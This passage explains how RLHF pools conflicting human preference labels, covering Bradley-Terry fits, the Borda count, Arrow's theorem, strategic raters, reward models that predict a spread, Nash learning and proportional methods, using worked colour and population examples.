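This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the model also predicts that strong preferences lead to faster choices. In the tilted-bars experiment, average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most.

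Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can reveal the average strength of preference in a group, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, the votes favor A, but the 40 will tend to answer faster, which is evidence that their preference is stronger. The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary *b*, meaning that they are equally cautious. The method worked on simulated data and on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, but standard datasets of chatbot comparisons don't record response times.

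Response times can be harder to use in real comparisons of text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on the relative strength of preferences, using response times compared only within the same rater. With simulated response times, it matched an ordinary reward model with 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, which contains real judgments by 227 crowdworkers, the times were not a useful signal. Those raters also had to fill in ratings and justifications, so the recorded times may mostly reflect that work rather than the time spent choosing.

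More basically, response times can't reveal a difference that the rater doesn't perceive. The drift *v* depends on the perceived difference, so a rater who never notices the dangerous dose will take as long as if it weren't there. A long response time may mean that the answers are close or that the rater is struggling with a difference they can't quite identify. Response times are better for catching neglect, since someone who chooses between two 800-word answers in five seconds can't have read both.

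In the MultiPref experiment, agreement between raters worked better than time as a measure of how strong each preference was. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. But a unanimous group may have all missed the same mistake, like the five hurried raters who all skimmed.

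## What happens when many raters' answers are pooled into one score

Even if every rater notices everything that matters and answers honestly, the developer still has to combine their labels into one score per output, and those scores can rank the outputs in an order that most raters reject.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A chatbot has to name the best color, and five people rank its possible answers. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue therefore beats both red and green by three to two, and all five prefer red to green.

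### Majority labels and fitted scores

One way to pool the answers is to take a majority vote on each pair and store only the winner. The five people then produce three labels: blue over red, blue over green and red over green. These labels put blue first, which is what most people want.

Majority voting works best when a pair has a right answer that raters sometimes miss. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Some developers also give more weight to raters who seem more reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this by assuming that a "latent true preference" lies behind the conflicting labels on each pair, though it treats this preference as a statistical device and not as an objectively correct answer. But raters with sincere but unusual preferences will disagree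 with the others much as careless raters do, so they may lose influence too.

Majority labels also discard the margin of victory. Red's 5–0 win over green and blue's 3–2 win over red are each recorded simply as a win, so a reward model can't learn from these labels that people disagreed about blue and red.

The other common method is to fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's labels instead of taking a vote. If all five people judge all three pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

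| Pair | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model ranks red first. It predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%, and its other two predictions are also off by about 18 percentage points.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked whether a trained system inherits this ranking. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by people with these preferences, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The trained model answered "red" almost every time. One-word answers from simulated people differ greatly from real chatbot data, but the experiment shows that the later training steps don't correct the problem.

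### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Red comes first because it has the most wins in total. Five people prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue, which makes 7. Blue has 6 wins, 3 over red and 3 over green, and green has 2, both over blue. Ranking options by total wins is called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit always produces the same order if the labels are unlimited, every pair appears equally often and the model can give each output any score.

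The proof starts from the condition that appeared in the attention example, where the best fit had to predict the right total number of wins for each output. In symbols, every output *a* must satisfy

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

where *p(a, c)* is the share of people who prefer *a* to *c*. The left side is *a*'s predicted wins and the right side its actual wins. Now suppose *a* has more actual wins than *b* but no higher a score. The model would then predict that *a* does no better than *b* against any third output, and no better than *b* when the two meet. So *a*'s predicted total couldn't be higher than *b*'s, although its actual total is. This is a contradiction, so the output with more wins must have the higher score.

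Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. In this example, the hidden context is which rater gave each label. Uneven attention caused a similar misranking in the earlier example, but here nobody overlooks anything.

Red may be the right winner. Everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. If each step down the ranking lowers a person's satisfaction by the same amount, red gives the group the highest average. But comparisons don't show how large the steps are, and the Borda count in effect treats them as equal.

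This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and collects feedback mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do. Including it raises average satisfaction by 1.2, but 80% of the labels go against it, so its score comes out about 1.4 lower than the alternative's. (The paper also warns that letting the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous.)

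No other algorithm could reliably recover the average from the same labels. The labels split 50–50 whether half the users gain 3 from an output and half lose 1, for an average of +1, or half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1.

The fitted order matches the order of the outputs' average values if people's opinions vary independently around each average and vary in the same way for every output. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when people are much more divided about some outputs than others.

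Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters receive. In Anthropic's public dataset, some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction, so that a reward model couldn't guess the instruction from the prompt. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 4% of pairs, and one trained only on helpfulness labels preferred it in 52%. A model trained on an equal mix of both preferred it in 25%.

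### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

The Borda result depends on every pair appearing equally often. When some pairs appear more often, the fit matches the weighted totals instead, which can change the winner in the color example.

| How often each pair appears | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Red–blue twice as often as the others | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
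| Red–blue four times as often | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0 |
| Red–green never | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

The people and their opinions are the same in every row. All five people prefer red to green, but the two tie in the last row because nobody compared them directly. A developer who buys extra labels for closely contested pairs may therefore change the ranking without meaning to.

The winner also depends on the set of outputs being compared. If the chatbot can only answer "red" or "blue", blue wins by three to two. In the two-color version of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, the trained model almost always answered "blue". Adding green, which nobody ranks first, makes red the winner. A chatbot can write countless answers to most prompts, and raters see only the few that some model happened to generate. Comparing every pair equally often isn't a neutral choice for the developer, because it only covers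 pairs within that set.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet three reasonable conditions at once for every possible set of opinions. The first is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The second is that the group's order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person may dictate the result.

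A Bradley-Terry fit that follows the Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose the three people who like blue best had ranked green above red. Nobody has changed their order of red and blue, but the totals are now 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue overtakes red.

Majority voting on each pair meets that condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. If Ana ranks red, blue, green, Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red, then red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two to one. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three colors the same score. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated a population like this, RLHF produced a model that always answered "green", even though the preferences gave no reason to favor it.

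Arrow's theorem does not rule out an AI system that is faithful to a group. The theorem requires a method to work for every possible set of opinions, and actual opinions may be easier to combine. For example, if people disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority votes will not form a cycle. The theorem also assumes that the group needs a single ranking, whereas a chatbot can vary its answers or give different users different ones. It does not imply that all methods are equally bad, but it does mean that a developer has to choose which condition to give up. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's labels makes that choice by default.

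Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only people's rankings. Pairwise labels, like rankings, don't record how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another, so producing numerical scores doesn't by itself exempt a reward model from the theorem.

### When even a unanimous preference loses

In the color example, the model could give each color any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so the scores of similar outputs are tied together. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features. They test two requirements. Pareto optimality requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can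 express it.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both, as can a broad class of similar training losses, even when every person has compared every pair. Their construction is easier to follow with concrete features. Suppose a reward model scores answers on detail and warmth:

- Answer A has detail 2 and warmth 1.
- Answer B has detail 1 and warmth 1.
- Answer C has detail 0 and warmth 0.

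Each answer also has a near-copy with slightly less detail, and C's copy is slightly warmer too. 60% of raters like both detail and warmth, but value warmth twice as much. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. All raters therefore prefer C's copy to C, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it has less detail.

The fit depends mostly on the larger differences. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60–40, and the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of about 0. These weights score C's copy below C, even though every rater prefers the copy. C and its copy are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss, and correcting the mistake would worsen the predictions for the larger differences.

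Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But when outputs are scored by a weighted sum of features, any method that uses only the winner of each majority vote must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. They construct a rule that meets both requirements. It considers only rankings that some set of weights could produce and that never reverse a unanimous preference. Among the outputs that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way.

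These proofs establish that failures can happen, but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Large reward models learn their own features, so they can probably separate near-copies better than a fixed two-feature score can. When a model can score each output independently and every pair appears equally often, the Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference.

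### When RLHF does respect majorities

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does when pooling is this fragile. Developers usually pay for one label per comparison. Suppose every pair of outputs for a prompt is judged by exactly one person. The recorded share of raters who prefer a given output in a pair is then either 0% or 100%, and an output's total wins equal the number of other outputs it beat. With *n* outputs, one that beats all the others has *n* − 1 wins and every other output has at most *n* − 2, so the unbeaten output gets the highest score. If the labels are all consistent with one ranking, the fit recovers that ranking too.

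Xiao and colleagues argue that this resembles practice. They cite OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in which a rater ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons.

The result is correct, but the "majority" on each pair is now one person. In the color example, suppose a randomly chosen person judges each pair. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and beats green with probability 0.6, while red always beats green. Blue wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. Red comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three colors tie. The fit respects the labels it has, but they put the population's favorite first in only about a third of cases. (If one person judges all three pairs, blue comes first 60% of the time.)

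A reward model also generalizes across similar prompts. If thousands of prompts ask for a favorite color and each has one label, the model will average those labels and recover roughly the original shares, so the Borda count applies again. The argument therefore explains why a model might fit the labels on each prompt well, but it doesn't establish that RLHF follows the majority of a population.

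Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental", a side effect of limited budgets, and warn that developers who collect several labels per pair could lose it. They propose replacing the labels on each pair with one majority label before training. They prove that the fitted scores then rank outputs by how many others each beats in a majority vote (the Copeland rule), so blue would come first in the color example. They can also guarantee that unanimous preferences are preserved because, unlike Ge and colleagues, they let the model score each output freely.

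Majority labels are useful when raters are trying to identify the same correct answer, because they remove errors. If raters want different things, a majority label records only what the larger group prefers. Even if that group is only 51% of raters, the dataset no longer shows that the other 49% disagreed.

### Raters who exaggerate

So far everyone has answered honestly, but people who know how the pooling works can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Three people like blue best, but under the Borda count blue loses to red if they tell the truth. If two of them choose green whenever they see red against green, red drops from 7 wins to 5, and blue wins with 6. If only one of them does this, red and blue tie.

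In this case the majority gets its favorite because raters lied, but the labels now record that 40% of people prefer green to red, when nobody does. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in ordinary RLHF have the same incentive to lie, because the fitted scores follow the Borda count.

Other pooling rules can be much easier to exploit. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who divide 100% between two answers instead of picking one. Suppose one rater favors the first answer by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favors the second by 80% to 20%. A cautious developer might give each answer the lowest percentage it got from any rater, then rescale the two to total 100%. Honest reports yield minimums of 20% and 40%, which rescale to 33% and 67%. But however many raters disagree, the lone rater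 can get their preferred 60% to 40% result by reporting 87% to 13%, which changes the minimums to 20% and 13%.

It's unclear how often raters behave this way. A paid worker who labels a few hundred pairs out of a million can barely affect the result and may not care about it. But in research that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, some people departed from their own judgments when they believed their answers would train a system. Exaggeration seems more likely when the group is small, when a campaign coordinates its members, or when votes determine the rankings on a public leaderboard. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field.

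### What it costs to discourage exaggeration

Park and colleagues propose charging raters for their influence at rates that make honesty each rater's best strategy. Such schemes often build on an auction design in which each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else, so exaggerating costs them more than they gain. These schemes are hard to apply to labels because a developer could adjust a contractor's pay but could not realistically charge chatbot users for rating a response. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), research on such incentives typically assumes contracted professionals, although ordinary users probably have more reason to exaggerate because they have to live with the resulting system.

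In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for a method that needs no payments. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They show that two existing methods for pooling diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case for one of them, a single rater pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting system gives the group almost no satisfaction on average, even though a good system was available.

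Full protection against strategic raters can also greatly lower average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on a 1970s voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Suppose it follows one of ten raters. That rater values output A at 1 and output B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for an average satisfaction of 0.1, when B would have given almost 1. With *k* raters, the worst case is no better than 1/*k* of the achievable average. More labels don't help, because the loss comes from the rule itself. The loss can be smaller, though, because a fixed person's choice will often suit others too.

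A weaker guarantee requires giving up much less. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each rater, then take the median weight on each feature. If five raters' weights on humor are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater answers as though their weight were 30, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1. The drawback is that a rater who really does care ten times as much as the others also gets no extra influence.

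The method also allows for the uncertainty in each rater's estimated weights, and this uncertainty leaves a small incentive to lie. If *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of labels per rater, the most a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), as long as their comparisons cover the features well. The loss in average satisfaction has a bound of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

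up to constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best available behavior. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second, so doubling the number of raters means quadrupling the labels from each one just to keep the second term where it was.

Current datasets are far too small for this. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per person, while a language model's internal representation of a text can have thousands of features. The proof also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. This is hard with text, because an answer can rarely become more detailed without becoming longer.

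## Pooling methods that keep disagreement, and how they compare

Majority labels and single fitted scores discard most of what raters disagreed about. How much this matters depends on why they disagreed.

### Why raters disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only pooled labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each output from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different outputs and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

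Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often several per pair. These were among the most common:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
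| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one output, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and ambiguous prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements (the analysis that Xu and colleagues cite). But they inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters. If someone clicks at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result looks like a difference of taste about length. The table is good evidence that people could reasonably disagree about these pairs, but weaker evidence that the raters disagreed for those reasons.

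In PRISM, which collected ratings from people with known backgrounds, Kirk and colleagues identified groups of participants who had asked the chatbots the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Their ratings still differed. No model suited most people, either. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among four.

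Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the average result for the US population was better than when the 100 were representative, but the result for non-white participants was worse.

### Training on vote shares

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the share of raters who chose each output, known as a soft label. Training then fits the gap between the two outputs' scores to that share, whereas a majority label treats the share as 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Soft labels require several raters per pair. With four raters per pair, 10,000 labels cover 2,500 pairs instead of 10,000.

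Training on vote shares and training on individual votes have the same target scores, but they can perform differently. In an image-labeling task, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that individual votes worked better when each image had only a few votes, and that the two methods performed equally well when the full distribution of votes was available.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people systematically disagree, the observed distribution of their answers is a far better training target than any one person's vote. The measured benefits are less consistent. In detecting sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that training on the share of annotators who chose each label, or on individual annotators' labels, changed where predictions matched the annotators more than it changed how closely they matched overall. The models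 ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones.

Results for reward models are mixed too. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on MultiPref with both kinds of label. The majority-trained model was more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with an intended right answer (75.9% against 71.7%). The share-trained model was more accurate on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%). It was also less overconfident there, with an average squared error of 0.236 against 0.295. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

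A share-trained model still gives each output one score, so the Borda result applies and red still wins in the color example. The model also can't distinguish indifference from conflict, because an even split produces a score gap of 0 in both cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small gaps could help find contested pairs. Using Bradley-Terry models trained on every individual label, they in effect compared the gap for a strongly diverging pair with the gap for an agreed pair. The diverging pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

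### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each output. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a spread σ, and training makes the observed labels as likely as possible under

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

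where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The input is the same set of ordinary comparisons.

The model can learn about spread because a divisive output's win rates against other outputs are closer to 50%. Suppose an answer with a mean of 0 is compared with a worse one that has a mean of −2 and a spread of 1. The better answer should win 92% of the time if its own spread is 1, but only 74% if its spread is 3.

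The predicted spreads can reveal that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the fraction of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than from the spread within each output. This fraction was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, even though the model was not told which instruction each label followed.

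A developer can also use the spread to be cautious by scoring each output at the low end of its range. In the jailbreak test, the ordinary model trained on the same mix of labels preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so in 32% of pairs when judged by its mean and 13% when judged by its first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the low-end scoring, since predicting a range did slightly worse on its own. The same caution would presumably penalize a harmless joke that some people love and others find silly.

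Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the method by also training on ties and on whether a preference was slight or strong. Their mean-and-spread model ranked a pair that annotators strongly disagreed on above a pair they agreed on 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. A version that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 65%. These rates are high enough to help choose pairs to inspect but too low to rely on for any single pair. They used the method to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that has an AI judge score chatbots' answers. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others didn't, and the judge favored the complying answer every time.

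Ordinary comparisons do not determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. Scaling them all by the same factor is fairly harmless, since it doesn't change which outputs have the largest spreads. But in their experiments, the estimated spread closely followed the estimated mean, so it added little information.

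Their remedy is to ask two more questions about each output: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With the bars at 0 and 1, if 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

When trained on MultiPref, the versions with these extra labels reached between 78% and 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the share-trained model. The labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from people, and the comparison models did not use them, so some of the gain may reflect the judgments of stronger models. On PPE-P, the two versions that used AI judges were less accurate than the share-trained model (56.3% and 58.2%, against 59.3%), though training on other datasets gave better results. A spread that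 depends on AI judges' opinions is also doubtful evidence of how much people disagree.

### A set of reward models that splits as people do

A developer can also train several reward models and let them disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each model a weight and call the set pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the total weight of the models that prefer A equals the share of people who do. The set is calibrated to within ε if

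$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p)^2\big] \leq \varepsilon$$

where *p* is the share of people who prefer the first output in a pair, *p̂* is the weight of the models that prefer it, and the average runs over prompts and pairs.

In the color example, people held only two rankings, so two reward models with weights of 40% and 60% reproduce every share exactly. A single model that uses the larger group's ranking is off by 40 percentage points on two of the three pairs, for an average squared error of about 0.11.

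Halpern and colleagues prove that finding an exactly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every true share known. Unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can reliably find such a set in a reasonable time as the number of outputs grows.

An approximate set can be small. If a developer drew *k* people at random and gave each a reward model that matched their preferences, the share of them preferring a given response in any pair would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, where *p* is the share in the whole population. This is at most 1/(4*k*), so some set of *k* models has an average squared error no larger than that. The number of models needed for an error of ε therefore grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Twenty-five models are enough for an error of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, however many people there are. But this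 proof doesn't show how to find such a set, since the developer doesn't know anyone's full preferences.

Halpern and colleagues build a set of reward models from vote shares, without knowing which rater gave which label. They train one model on the shares, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights and repeat. On held-out prompts from four datasets, two to four models were usually enough to beat the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

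This comparison is easier to win than it sounds, because it treats the single model as choosing the majority's favorite with complete certainty. Two reward models that disagree on everything would predict 50% for every pair. If the majority share is *m*, their squared error is (*m* − 0.5)², while the single model's is (1 − *m*)². The difference is 0.75 − *m*, so the two useless models win whenever majorities average below 75%. They average 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The result for Reddit summaries, where they average 84%, is better evidence that the method learns something about people's views. (The fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, averages 76%, but its votes come from models.)

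Some models in a calibrated set may give extreme judgments. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with people far more often than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak when people are very divided. In MultiPref, even the best single model must disagree with raters about 37% of the time. No model can disagree three times as often, since that would exceed 100%, and for any cutoff below that, the theorem allows outliers to make up over half of the total weight.

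### Two populations with identical preference shares

A perfectly calibrated set can still misrepresent the population, because different mixtures of people can produce the same shares. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example of two populations ranking three outputs. In the first, a third of people rank them A > B > C, a third B > A > C, and a third C > A > B. In the second, two thirds rank them A > B > C and a third C > B > A. In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C.

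| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer A to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer B to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Like A best | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Like B best | 1/3 | 0 |
| Like C best | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A third of the first population likes B best, but nobody in the second does. Even with unlimited anonymous labels, a developer would learn the first three rows exactly but not which population supplied them. A set of reward models copied from either population would be perfectly calibrated to both.

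The missing information is which labels came from the same person. If the developer asks each rater to compare B with A and B with C, a third of the first population will choose B both times, while nobody in the second will. Developers therefore have good reason to keep anonymous rater identifiers and collect several labels from each person. Xu and colleagues urge dataset builders to release individual annotators' labels, as HelpSteer2 eventually did.

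Asking each person about more pairs helps only if the pairs overlap usefully. When a developer wants to know how often each output is the favorite, Halpern and colleagues suggest collecting full rankings or asking people to pick the best of several outputs.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning skips scores altogether. The developer trains a model to predict what share of people would prefer one output to another, then looks for a mix of outputs that does well against every alternative:

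$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \; \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2)\big]$$

Here *y*₁ comes from the mix π₁ and *y*₂ from a rival mix π₂, as if two players each submitted an output and a random person chose between them. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a mix that no rival beats more than half the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

In the color example, blue beats both other colors, so the equilibrium is to answer "blue" every time. When Ana, Bob and Carla's votes form a cycle, the equilibrium is to answer with each color a third of the time.

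Nash learning therefore uses the disagreement in the data but usually gives the majority's answer. Kim and colleagues point out that if 50.1% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium always picks A, and changing a few votes makes it always pick B. The same is true of RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses errors in the measured shares by choosing the mix with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible shares.

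An average win rate can also hide bad outcomes for some people. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) argues that two systems can have the same average win rate while one does much worse in its worst cases, and proposes a version of Nash learning that accounts for the whole distribution of outcomes.

### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want a system to produce each output about as often as people rank it first. They can't calculate those shares from anonymous comparisons, but they can calculate an upper limit for each. Everyone who ranks output A first prefers it to every other output, so the share who rank A first can't exceed the share who choose A in the comparison where it does worst. Kim and colleagues call this limit *u*, and set each output's probability to its *u* divided by the sum of all the outputs' *u* values.

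For the two populations in the table, *u* is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. The sum is 4/3, so the system gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. These frequencies match neither population exactly, but in both, each output's frequency is at least 75% of its share of fans.

The method gives exact proportions in the color example. The table compares the method with the other ways of pooling the same votes, assuming that nothing holds the system near its starting model.

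| Method | Color example | 51% prefer A, 49% prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | Always blue | Always A |
| One score, vote shares | Always red | Always A |
| Nash learning | Always blue | Always A |
| Random draw from a calibrated set | 60% blue, 40% red | 51% A, 49% B |
| Proportional method | 60% blue, 40% red | 51% A, 49% B |

Giving each group its proportional share means sometimes passing over popular answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group even a small part of its share and also always choose an output that beats all the others. They measured this tradeoff using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. RLHF's recommendation beat a random movie 77.8% of the time and Nash learning's 77.1%, but both gave the fans of some movies none of their share. The proportional method's recommendation won only 59.9% of the time, but the fans of every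 movie got at least 49% of their share.

The trade-off was much smaller when a language model was fine-tuned for two simulated groups, one wanting friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones. The proportional method gave the worst-served group 50% of its share and had a win rate of 84.0%, compared with 38% and 84.8% for DPO. Kim and colleagues regard the results as initial evidence. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, both supplied the groups' preferences and classified the answers. Their measure counts only first choices, so it gives no credit when someone gets their second choice, even if they like it nearly as much as their first.

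Proportional methods reward exaggeration less than the Borda count does. In the movie test, one group's lying raised the probability of its favorite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under one setting of the proportional method. A simpler rule, which draws one person at random and gives that person's favorite, removes the incentive to lie altogether. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, known as random dictatorship, as its main example of a method that rewards honesty. But a developer can't apply it using only preference shares, because Kim and colleagues' two populations have the same shares and the rule would have to give them different results.

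### How much satisfaction a method can lose

The methods so far pursue different goals, so it helps to compare them on one measure. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well each does at giving people high average satisfaction. They put each person's satisfaction with an output on a scale from 0 to 1, and define a method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average satisfaction}}{\text{average satisfaction the method delivers}}$$

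with unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that some population gets only a fifth of what was possible.

The bounds depend on β, which again measures how strongly people's choices depend on their satisfaction. With β = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. For large β, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Method | No constraint | System must stay near its starting model |
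|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least β, at most a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, or unbounded |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

An example shows why even the best method can lose so much. Let β = 10, and suppose a chatbot can give answer A or any of 100 others. About 32% of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 68% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, people in the small group almost always choose A. People in the large group choose the other answer only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak. A therefore gets 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.27, or about 50%, of the votes against each rival, and the other answers tie with one another.

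Every pair is a tie, so no method can find A except by luck. A would give an average satisfaction of 0.32, about 4.6 times the 0.07 that any other answer gives. The general bound of β/2 would be 5.

The loss shrinks when people choose less sharply (when β is small), because a strong preference then produces a much more lopsided vote than a weak one, so the vote shares reveal something about strength. When β is large, both produce nearly unanimous votes. Asking the same person about the same pairs many times would also reveal strength, and Gölz and colleagues note that enough such labels would in principle allow a perfect result.

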